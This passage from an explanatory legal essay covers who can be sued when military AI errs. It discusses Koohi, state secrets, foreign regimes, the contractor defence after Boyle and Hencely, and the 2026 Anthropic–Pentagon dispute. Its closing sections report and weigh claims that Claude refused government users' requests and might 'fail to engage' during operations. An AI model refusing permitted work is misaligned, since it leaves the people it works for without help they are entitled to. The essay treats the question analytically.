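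Other judges disagreed. In another suit over the same airliner, *Nejad v. United States*, Tashima (1989) held that courts had no standards for deciding whether a crew in combat had taken reasonable care. Andrew Kleinfeld, one of the judges in *Koohi*, would also have refused to hear such a claim if he had needed to decide the point. The disagreement matters because Congress could remove an immunity by amending a statute, but it probably couldn't make judges decide a question that the Constitution gives to another branch of government.

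Reinhardt's court could hear the families' case but dismissed it under the combatant-activities exception. Reinhardt held that the exception applied even though Congress had not declared war on Iran, because "time of war" covers any organised and significant series of clashes with another nation's forces that the executive has deliberately entered. The families had also relied on the Public Vessels Act, which allows suits over government ships. That Act contains no exception for combat, but the court read one into it.

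He inferred three purposes behind the exception:

- Liability makes people more careful, and Congress "certainly did not want our military personnel to exercise great caution" when they might need to act boldly, or to worry about lawsuits during life-or-death decisions.
- Tort law compensates innocent victims, but war produces so many that it would make little sense to pay only those whom American negligence had harmed.
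- Tort law also punishes, and few Americans would want to punish service members for injuring enemy soldiers or civilians while trying to save their own lives.

The reason about caution is the one that matters for the comparison with companies. Reinhardt accepted the standard theory of liability, citing Calabresi, and treated it as grounds for keeping liability out of combat. This is a very clear statement of claim (b), that the law spares militaries the pressures on companies. But it was the court's own reconstruction of what Congress wanted, and Reinhardt acknowledged that the records of the debates on the act are no help.

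His reasoning fits some decisions better than others. The captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide, and if the aircraft had been hostile, he might have lost his ship by hesitating for fear of a lawsuit. But the engineers who designed the ship's displays had years, and a little more caution from them would not have made anyone hesitate under fire. Many of the decisions that determine whether an AI system will make a deadly mistake are also made without that time pressure, such as what data to train it on and what error rate to accept. Yet the exception protects the government from any claim that arises from combat, no matter how long before the battle someone made the careless decision.

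There is some justification for making the exception this broad. Almost any combat error can be redescribed as a failure of equipment or training, so an exception limited to decisions under fire might protect very little. Courts would also have to judge whether the Navy should have spent more on displays and less on missiles, which is hard to do without knowing what else the Navy needed.

The families would have lost even if Aegis had been entirely to blame. Reinhardt wrote that the exception applies whether the missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb", and whether the military acts carefully or negligently. The government would also have been immune if the military had deliberately attacked a plane it knew was civilian. The court did not need to apply Hand's test for negligence, because the military owes no duty of care to the people it attacks. It dismissed the claims against Aegis's makers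 for much the same reason, although later law on suppliers makes that part of the decision less secure.

### What victims can still do

Governments can bring claims against each other where individuals can't. Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice in May 1989, arguing that the attack on the airliner had broken two aviation treaties. The case never reached a judgment. Under the *Settlement Agreement on the Case Concerning the Aerial Incident*, signed in February 1996, the United States agreed to pay $131.8m, including $61.8m for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. The agreement records the United States' "deep regret" and provides that the settlement sets no legal precedent.

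The heirs' share averaged about $249,000 per victim. The Spokesman-Review reported in 1996 that families would receive $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. American officials said most of the remaining $70m settled a separate banking dispute, and denied Iran's claim that $30m of the total was for the aircraft. According to an American fact sheet cited in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran United States Claims Tribunal* (2016), none of the money would go to Iran's government.

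The payment was substantial, but the families waited more than seven years for it and needed their government to pursue the claim. The money also did not have to come from the Navy's budget. The Justice Department's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) concluded that the government could pay settlements over the airliner from the Judgment Fund, a permanent pot of public money for claims against the United States. Another government might not be able to bring such a case, because the court can only hear disputes that both states have agreed to let it decide. The aviation treaties that Iran invoked over the airliner would not help the families of children who died in a school.

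States also make voluntary payments, usually without admitting fault. The United States offered them to the families of the airliner victims soon after the attack, for what the president called humanitarian reasons. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The Pentagon apologised and promised condolence payments, but disciplined nobody. Families can't sue for such a payment or for a larger one. When a state can choose whether to pay and how much, the prospect of paying gives it little reason to be careful.

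Criminal law covers some cases that civil suits don't, and a soldier who is immune from suits for money can still be prosecuted. But the main war crime relevant to AI errors is attacking civilians on purpose. An officer who honestly relied on a computer's wrong answer will rarely have committed it, and a commander can usually be held responsible for subordinates' crimes only if a subordinate committed one.

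People harmed outside combat are in a much better legal position. The driver in Arizona could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act if the drone's operator was careless or if someone had ignored a binding safety rule. People abroad can sometimes claim from the army directly. The Army's claims regulations, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lift the foreign-country bar for some claims, so a farmer may be paid if an army lorry knocks down his wall, but they exclude harm from combat. Much military AI is used for office work, maintenance or logistics, where errors are more likely than targeting errors to fall within the ordinary rules.

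### Evidence that victims can't get

Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations with ChatGPT, but the military holds the evidence that a victim of a mistaken air strike would need, and will normally have classified it. The victim would need to know which version of the software the military used, what images it received, what confidence score it gave, and what the operator saw on the screen. They would also need the test results to show that someone should have expected the error.

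If a victim gets to court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued, and the Air Force refused to give them its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without looking at the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and the families argued that it had contained nothing worth keeping secret.

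Tashima set out the safeguards in *Nejad*. The head of the department that controls the information must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim, and the court must then decide whether the claim is justified. But judges are reluctant to overrule a defence secretary about military secrets, and once they accept the privilege it is absolute, so a claimant's need for the evidence can't outweigh it.

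The privilege can also end a case where the government isn't a defendant. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 American sailors. The estate of one sailor sued companies involved in the ship's defences, including Phalanx, a gun designed to detect and shoot down missiles automatically. Courts dismissed the suit in 1990 and 1991 because nobody could decide whether the systems were defective without secret information about how they worked. A suit over targeting software could easily end the same way, even if Congress removed every immunity.

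So even if militaries had no immunity, secrecy would make lawsuits a weaker deterrent, as it does when companies' harms are hidden. Some countries have looked for a compromise. Since 2013, British judges have been able to examine secret evidence in civil cases without showing it to the claimant, and a security-cleared lawyer represents the claimant's interests. The case can then go ahead, but the claimant may lose without learning why.

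### Britain, Germany and Israel

British soldiers can sue their government more easily than American soldiers can. Parliament ended Britain's version of the Feres rule in 1987, but a narrower doctrine called combat immunity still protects the government from negligence claims over active operations. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court had to decide how far this immunity extends. Some of the claims came from a friendly-fire accident in Iraq in 2003, when one British Challenger tank fired on another, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and injuring other soldiers. The claimants said the ministry should have fitted the tanks with better identification equipment and trained the crews better. Other claims concerned soldiers who died when bombs hit their lightly armoured Land Rovers.

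The court voted four to three to let the negligence claims go to trial. Lord Hope, for the majority, held that combat immunity did not automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the battlefield, although he warned courts not to impose unrealistic duties on the armed forces. The dissenting judges feared that this distinction, which *Koohi* doesn't draw, would bring lawyers into almost every military operation. The court did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent, but in 2017 the government apologised to a soldier's mother for delays in providing better vehicles than the Land Rover in which the soldier had died.

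The tank claims complicate the argument that liability slows militaries down, because the soldiers complained that the army had been too slow to give them new technology. A defence ministry worried about similar claims would have reason to speed up its purchase of AI that recognises friendly vehicles, as well as to test it properly.

Foreign civilians have also won cases in Britain, where the High Court awarded damages in 2017 to four Iraqis for unlawful detention or ill-treatment by British forces. Those cases were about prisoners rather than air strikes. In 2021 Parliament set a six-year limit on most claims for injury or death in overseas operations, and an investigation into classified software could take up much of that time.

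The German case arose from an air strike in September 2009, when a German colonel near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The bombs killed dozens of civilians who had gathered around the tankers. Bereaved relatives sued the German state, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims in 2016. It held that the German law on compensation for wrongs by public officials does not cover armed operations abroad. It also found that the colonel had not breached his duty, because he had used the information available to him and had no reason to expect civilians at the site. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court let the result stand on the facts, but doubted that operations abroad could be wholly exempt from that law.

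The finding about the colonel matters for AI because it does not depend on immunity. If an officer acts lawfully on the best information available, and that information comes from software with a good record, a court may well find that the officer was not careless. The victims would then need to show that somebody was careless in building, testing or buying the software, and for that they would again need the military's records.

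Israel's bar is wider. A 1952 law exempts the state from liability for acts of war, and parliament has since extended the definition to cover many operations against terrorism, including some in which soldiers were not in immediate danger. In 2006 the Supreme Court struck down an amendment that would have stopped people in declared conflict zones from suing even over harm unrelated to combat. But in 2022 it upheld another provision, which bars claims by residents of enemy territory, a category that has included Gaza since 2014. A resident of Gaza who sued because an Israeli targeting system wrongly selected their house would face both that provision and the exemption for acts of war.

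All four countries make it very hard for foreign civilians to recover damages for a mistaken strike. They differ much more on claims by their own soldiers. A British soldier has a realistic chance of winning a case that an American soldier would lose at once.

### AI laws that leave out defence

New laws on AI mostly exclude military uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems that public bodies or private companies sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, defence is mainly a matter for the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. If a police force later adopts a military system, the act applies to that use. In the same year, the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, opened for signature a treaty on AI that excludes all matters relating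 to national defence.

These exemptions hurt victims less than they might seem to, and more indirectly, because neither law was designed mainly to provide compensation. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk civilian systems to test them, keep technical records and build in automatic logs. Someone harmed by a faulty medical system could cite a breach of those duties, and might use the logs to prove what went wrong. The act gives someone harmed by a faulty targeting system no such duty to cite and no right to any log.

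## Can the companies that supply a military be sued?

Sovereign immunity protects the government but doesn't automatically cover the companies that build its weapons and software. In the United States, an injured person can sue a military supplier under state law on negligence or defective products. The supplier's main protection is the government contractor defence, a rule that judges created to shield suppliers from suits over what the government specified or ordered. A case often depends on who made the decision that went wrong. That may be hard to establish with AI, because a customer can ask for a result without specifying how the model should reach it.

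### An escape hatch that opened outwards

In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing among other things that the escape hatch should not have opened outwards, since the water held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

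The Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) set out the defence that still applies. Sikorsky's contract required a hatch that opened outwards, but the father argued that state law required a different design, and the company couldn't obey both. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five to four, held that federal law overrides state law in such a conflict. He reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment is the kind of policy judgement that the discretionary-function exception protects, because it can mean giving up some safety for better performance in combat. He also argued that if juries could make suppliers pay damages for that choice, suppliers would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices.

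A supplier has to meet three conditions to use the defence:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Scalia included the duty to warn because a supplier might otherwise hide a danger to avoid losing the contract. But the duty covers only what the supplier actually knows. A company that never tests its target-recognition model in fog has no bad results to disclose, and it may keep the defence unless the contract required the test.

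Scalia also gave two examples that matter for AI. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can add a safety feature that state law requires without breaking the contract, so the defence would not generally apply. It also would not apply if an official ordered stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happened to open outwards, because the government would have had no particular interest in how the hatches worked.

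### Wider protection in wartime

*Boyle* was about the design of equipment that failed in a peacetime exercise. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* describes how some lower courts went further. In 1993, a court in California dismissed a suit by the families of six Marines who died in Kuwait when an American missile missed its target and hit their vehicle. The families blamed a manufacturing fault, which nobody in government had chosen, but the court still protected the manufacturer, partly because it thought that fear of lawsuits could make wartime contractors too cautious. Twenty years later, a court in New Jersey refused to protect the maker of an allegedly faulty machine gun, reasoning that a manufacturing error is not a government decision.

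The most influential wartime ruling was *Saleh v. Titan* in 2009. Former prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a US Army prison in Iraq, alleged that employees of two companies providing interrogators and interpreters had tortured and abused them. A federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their state-law claims. It extended the combatant-activities exception to any contractor that was integrated into combat activities under military command. This meant a company could be immune even if its staff had broken the Army's rules, whereas *Boyle* had required a company to show that it had done what the government asked.

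### The bombing at Bagram

On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court ended this blanket protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, by six votes to three. The case arose from a suicide attack in November 2016 at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the company Fluor, was walking towards the site of a Veterans Day race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated his explosive vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a much worse attack.

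The Army required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to help the local economy, and it approved Nayeb's access to the base despite learning of his past involvement with the Taliban. But it made Fluor responsible for supervising him. Army investigators found that Nayeb had slept at work, left his post without permission and borrowed tools that his job didn't require, which he used to build the bomb. Fluor was supposed to escort him off the base after each shift, but it relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed he was missing for nearly an hour. The investigators concluded that the main cause was "Fluor's complacency and its lack of reasonable supervision of its personnel".

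Hencely couldn't sue the Army, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts followed *Saleh* and dismissed the case, and the government supported Fluor in the Supreme Court. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, pointed out that Congress wrote the combatant-activities exception for the government and never extended it to contractors, although it expressly protected some contractors elsewhere, such as those that test atomic weapons. *Boyle* didn't help Fluor either, because Fluor could have satisfied both the Army and South Carolina by watching Nayeb properly, while Sikorsky could not have obeyed both its contract and the state law that Boyle's father relied on.

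Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution rules out such suits in a combat zone because it gives Congress and the president the power to make war. Thomas answered with an 1804 case in which the court made a naval captain pay for seizing a Danish ship, even though he had acted on orders. He concluded that state law gives way only if the military ordered or authorised what the contractor did, so that the court can fairly treat it as the military's own decision.

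Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, doubted that a court could separate Fluor's mistakes from the Army's. Fluor had said it would blame the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base, so a jury might have to decide whether a wartime policy was reasonable. Lawyers could demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders, and contractors under fire might consider what a jury could say years later when deciding whether to follow an order. Alito also thought a court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, which would be hard even to identify. These are reasonable worries, but his solution would have protected Fluor even if it alone was at fault. The majority left Congress to decide whether contractors deserve that much protection.

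After the ruling, Hencely still has to prove that Fluor was negligent, and Fluor can try to show that the Army knew how the company supervised its workers and accepted it. But Alito noted that if South Carolina law applies, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army was also to blame. Because the Army is immune, a contractor could have to pay for the Army's carelessness as well as its own.

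### How contractors and Congress have responded

Lawyers for contractors disagree about how much the decision changed. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) quotes one who said it "does not change anything", since contractors can still invoke immunity in some cases. Another saw a "new risk" that companies would have to include in their prices if neither insurance nor the government covered it.

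*Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability in Hencely*, a note by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, advises contractors to gather evidence that the government approved how they carry out its policies. It also suggests buying more insurance, asking the government to pay for it, and refusing work that seems too dangerous. It doesn't suggest supervising staff better, although one wouldn't expect a note about litigation to do so.

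By August, courts had yet to work out much of what *Hencely* means. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor … Are Not Preempted* (2026) concluded that the ruling had also overturned the tests used by two other appeals courts, including the one that decided *Saleh*. It said Congress could restore the wider protection, write the new rule into statute, restrict protection further or leave the matter to judges. It did not name any bill that would make any of these changes.

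### Three AI suppliers

No court has applied these rules to military AI, so the following examples are analysis rather than settled law. Suppose software marks an American patrol as hostile and another unit fires on it. The *Feres* rule bars a wounded soldier from suing the government, so the soldier sues the company that supplied the software.

If the company sold the army its standard commercial model unchanged, the contractor defence would probably fail. The army would have bought the model much as Scalia's imaginary official bought stock helicopters, without choosing its features. Naming the version in the contract would not count as specifying its design. Even if the defence failed, the soldier would have to prove that the model was defective. The company could reply that it sold general-purpose software and that the army chose to use it for targeting. That would be a good answer unless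 the company had advertised the model for that purpose. If the army had ordered the company to remove a particular safeguard, the defence might cover harm caused by removing it, but not harm caused by the rest of the model.

A company that tuned a model to military specifications would have a better chance. Suppose the army decided that the software should flag any vehicle it rated at least 70% likely to be hostile, and the soldier argues that this threshold was too low. Because the army chose the threshold, the defence should succeed if the company followed it and disclosed the dangers it knew about. But if the soldier blames training data that contained no pictures of American vehicles in snow, and the contract set no requirements for training data, the case looks more like the air conditioner. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to protect a contractor sued over flooding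 in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina because the specifications for the work at issue were not precise enough. In the court's view, precise instructions for one part of a project do not protect a contractor's work on the rest.

Specifications for AI also raise a problem that those for a hatch do not. If the army accepts a model that is right 95% of the time, it is unclear whether a mistaken identification breaches the specification or falls within the 5% of errors that the army agreed to accept. The company would argue the latter. That seems persuasive if the errors are spread fairly evenly, but much less so if the company knew that the model was right only 60% of the time in snow and reported only the average.

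If the company runs the system itself, *Hencely* matters most. The contract might require the company's analysts to check every identification before sending it to the army, and they might skip the check on a busy night. Before April 2026, courts following *Saleh* would probably have dismissed the soldier's suit, because the analysts were working in a combat operation under military command. The soldier can now argue that the company disobeyed the army, as Fluor allegedly did. If the army had told the analysts to skip the check, the company would probably be protected.

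Judges could also refuse to hear a case if the military closely controlled the contractor's work, on the grounds that the matter belongs to Congress or the president, as some did over Iran Air 655. In 2009 one appeals court dismissed a suit over an accident in a contractor's fuel convoy in Iraq because the military controlled almost every aspect of the convoy. In a similar case in 2008, another appeals court let claims continue where it could separate the contractor's decisions from the Army's.

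| What the company does | Likely result of the soldier's suit | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sells its standard model unchanged | The contractor defence fails, but the soldier must still prove a defect | The army ordered the change that caused the harm |
| Tunes a model to military specifications | The defence succeeds if the army chose the feature at fault | The contract was vague, or the company hid a known danger |
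| Runs the system for the army | The suit can continue if the company broke the army's rules | The army ordered or approved what the company did |

The state secrets privilege could stop any of these suits, as it stopped the suit over the defences of the USS Stark. A foreign family whose house the software misidentified would find it harder to win than the soldier would. *Hencely* does not limit such suits to Americans, but *Koohi* reasoned that the military owes no duty of care to the people it attacks. That reasoning may still apply when the military itself chose to fire.

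### Who pays if the supplier loses

A supplier that loses in court may not have to pay the damages itself. Under Public Law 85-804, the president can authorise defence agencies to indemnify a contractor, which means promising to cover what the contractor owes to others. The promise covers only losses that insurance doesn't, and only those from risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". Another statute allows similar promises in military research contracts. An official might well accept that software controlling missile interceptors is unusually hazardous, but would find that harder to justify for an office chatbot.

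The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism products, such as software for detecting weapons at a stadium. If an approved product fails in a terrorist attack, the seller's liability is capped at the insurance the department requires it to carry, and courts can't award punitive damages. For products that pass a further review, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies. The act mainly concerns attacks that cause harm in the United States, so it would do little to protect a company whose targeting software failed in a war abroad.

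Contracts can also limit what a supplier owes the government. Under a standard federal clause for expensive equipment, the supplier generally doesn't have to pay if a defect destroys government property after delivery, unless its managers acted in bad faith. If faulty software crashed a $100m aircraft, the army might have to bear the whole loss. The clause doesn't bind an injured soldier or bystander, who never agreed to it.

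The biggest award to foreign victims against a contractor has not lasted. In 2008, Iraqis who had been held at Abu Ghraib sued CACI, a Virginia company that supplied civilian interrogators to the prison. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (2026) calls *Al Shimari v. CACI* the only suit by torture victims from the prison to reach trial. The men alleged that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning, not that the interrogators had abused them directly (Fortune, 2024). The first jury couldn't agree, but in November 2024 a second awarded three men $14m each, of which $11m was punitive damages.

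By then, according to Just Security, the only remaining claims were under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in American courts. An appeals court upheld the award in March 2026 by two votes to one. But in June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that the statute does not support modern human rights claims, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *CACI* explains. The appeals court then overturned the $42m award on 28 August and ordered the case dismissed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Al Shimari, et al. v. CACI*.

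Within about two months, the Supreme Court made it easier to sue contractors under state law and closed the legal route that the Abu Ghraib prisoners had used. Foreigners can still try to sue under state law, but for now American soldiers and civilians have gained much more from these rulings.

### Do suppliers stay cautious?

The contractor defence can weaken a supplier's reason to be careful even when it doesn't remove all liability. Suppose a company could spend $400,000 on testing its model in snow, which would cut the chance of a $100m accident from 2% to 1%. If the company had to pay for any accident, the tests would save it $1m on average, so it would run them. If it expected the contractor defence to succeed four times in five, the tests would save it only $200,000 on average, so it would skip them. If an indemnity covered the entire loss, the tests would save the company nothing.

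The defence can also protect a company that uses a lower standard than it would in civilian work. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2003 case in which a helicopter's tail fin came off after a contractor had serviced it. An inspection recommended by the industry would probably have found the fault, but the Army's maintenance procedures left that inspection out. The court protected the contractor because it had followed the procedures. An AI company in the same position would have little legal reason to run the tests it runs for commercial customers unless the army asked for them.

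Suppliers have a strong reason to tell the army about dangers they find, since they can lose the defence if they keep quiet. The army can then order more tests, restrict how soldiers use the model or accept the risk. But a company that would have had to repair a civilian product may only need to warn a military buyer. Since the army is largely immune from suits, the warning makes people safer only if something else gives the army a reason to act on it.

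*Hencely* restores more of the usual pressure on companies that run systems themselves, because working in a war is no longer a defense by itself. It should make them more careful to follow the army's rules, but it gives them little reason to question those rules. American soldiers are now among the claimants with the best chance of winning, so a company worried about lawsuits would also gain more from preventing friendly fire than from preventing strikes on foreign homes.

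Some companies may respond by leaving military work, as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. Even at its full value, the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth less than 4% of the company's annual revenue at the time, so a large AI developer could give up such a contract more easily than a specialist arms company could. Leaving would protect the developer, but a less careful supplier might replace it.

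Scalia treated higher prices as a reason to protect suppliers, but they are also one of the few ways liability can affect a military that is immune from lawsuits. Companies that expect to pay for accidents will charge the Pentagon more for software that is likely to cause them. Under a fixed-price contract, a careful company could offer a lower price because it expected fewer claims. A supplier would gain much less from being careful if the Pentagon reimbursed its costs, including its insurance.

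## Can a supplier's own limits bind its military customer?

Armed forces now buy the most capable AI models from private companies. A company that worries about lawsuits, its staff or its reputation can stop selling to an army or set conditions on its sales. So a cautious company might restrain the army that uses its software, even if no court would hear the victims of a military error.

A company that doesn't want an army to let its model choose targets without human approval can forbid this in the contract, train the model to refuse such requests, or withdraw the service. A contract term works only if the army obeys it or the company can detect violations. A model trained to refuse doesn't depend on the army's honesty, but it may also refuse requests the contract allows. Withdrawing the service hurts the army only until it finds another supplier. All of these issues came up in 2026, in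 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Claude.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin describes the dispute that followed, mostly from facts that neither side contested. Anthropic set looser rules for the military than for the public. The military rules allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which no person decides whether to attack.

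These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't read the military's prompts, and it couldn't change Claude or switch it off once it was running on military systems. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or another contractor. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

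In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. It wanted an "any lawful use" term, which lets the military use a model for any purpose the law allows, regardless of the supplier's usage policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the term into every contract for AI services, as part of the AI strategy that Sullivan quotes.

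Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, which can exclude it from defence contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies give priority to national defence orders. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

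Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no legal power to order that boycott.

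Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The memorandum justifying them came from Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company's terms of service should not add limits that Congress never passed. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

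The Pentagon was also worried that a model might refuse to work during an operation. Suppose a base uses software built on Claude to decide which incoming missiles to intercept, and the crew has twenty seconds. If the model mistakes the request for autonomous warfare and refuses, people may die before anyone can correct it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions, but twenty seconds is too short for such a call. A ban on autonomous weapons is also hard to word, because a literal one would cover automatic defensive guns such as Phalanx.

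Anthropic replied that its training and testing showed Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do. An agency might lawfully hold many separate records of someone's movements, purchases and opinions, but it never had enough staff to combine them for millions of people. A model could do that cheaply. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he wanted a veto over military operations.

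A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either of the prohibited uses. If that was true, the dispute was mostly about who would decide if the department later changed its mind. Under an "any lawful use" term, the only limits would be those in law or policy. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so the military would largely be setting its own limit on that use.

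Fear of lawsuits is a weak explanation for Anthropic's refusal. The government contractor defence requires a supplier to disclose known dangers, and Amodei had explained Claude's weaknesses to the Pentagon in detail by email. Anthropic could have signed the contract with that warning on record, though this would not have guaranteed the defence. By refusing, it went further than liability law required and lost a customer.

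### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The court thought that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military procurement during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

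In her final decision on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The statute at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She held that this covers covert acts, not a company's open arguments about its contract. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining justification was that it did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin therefore found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had not seriously considered milder measures.

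The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in a case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, and that Anthropic's motive didn't matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

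Katsas relied on evidence that Claude had refused requests from government users, and on a disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He also rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

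The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their conclusions about supply-chain risk can both stand. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm note, points out that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The two courts did disagree about why the government acted. Lin's view on that seems stronger, since the memorandum listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

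The evidence for the majority's worry about refusals was thin, though the worry is reasonable in principle. The refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to Claude's use in the overseas operation. The Pentagon tests each model before deployment with prompts that resemble real tasks. These tests should catch frequent refusals but could miss a rare one in an unusual situation, where a refusal might do the most damage. But any supplier's model could fail in that way, even if the supplier had accepted every lawful use.

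Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her view, Congress wrote the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and the ruling would force a contractor either to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

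On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises a similar concern in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asking whether a logistics company would also be a supply-chain risk if it wouldn't send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

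The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing, according to the legal news service Law360 (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings make a rehearing more likely than usual.

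Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and Lin explicitly said that it may. The litigation is about how much further the government can go in penalising a supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's limits.

### What OpenAI and the others accepted

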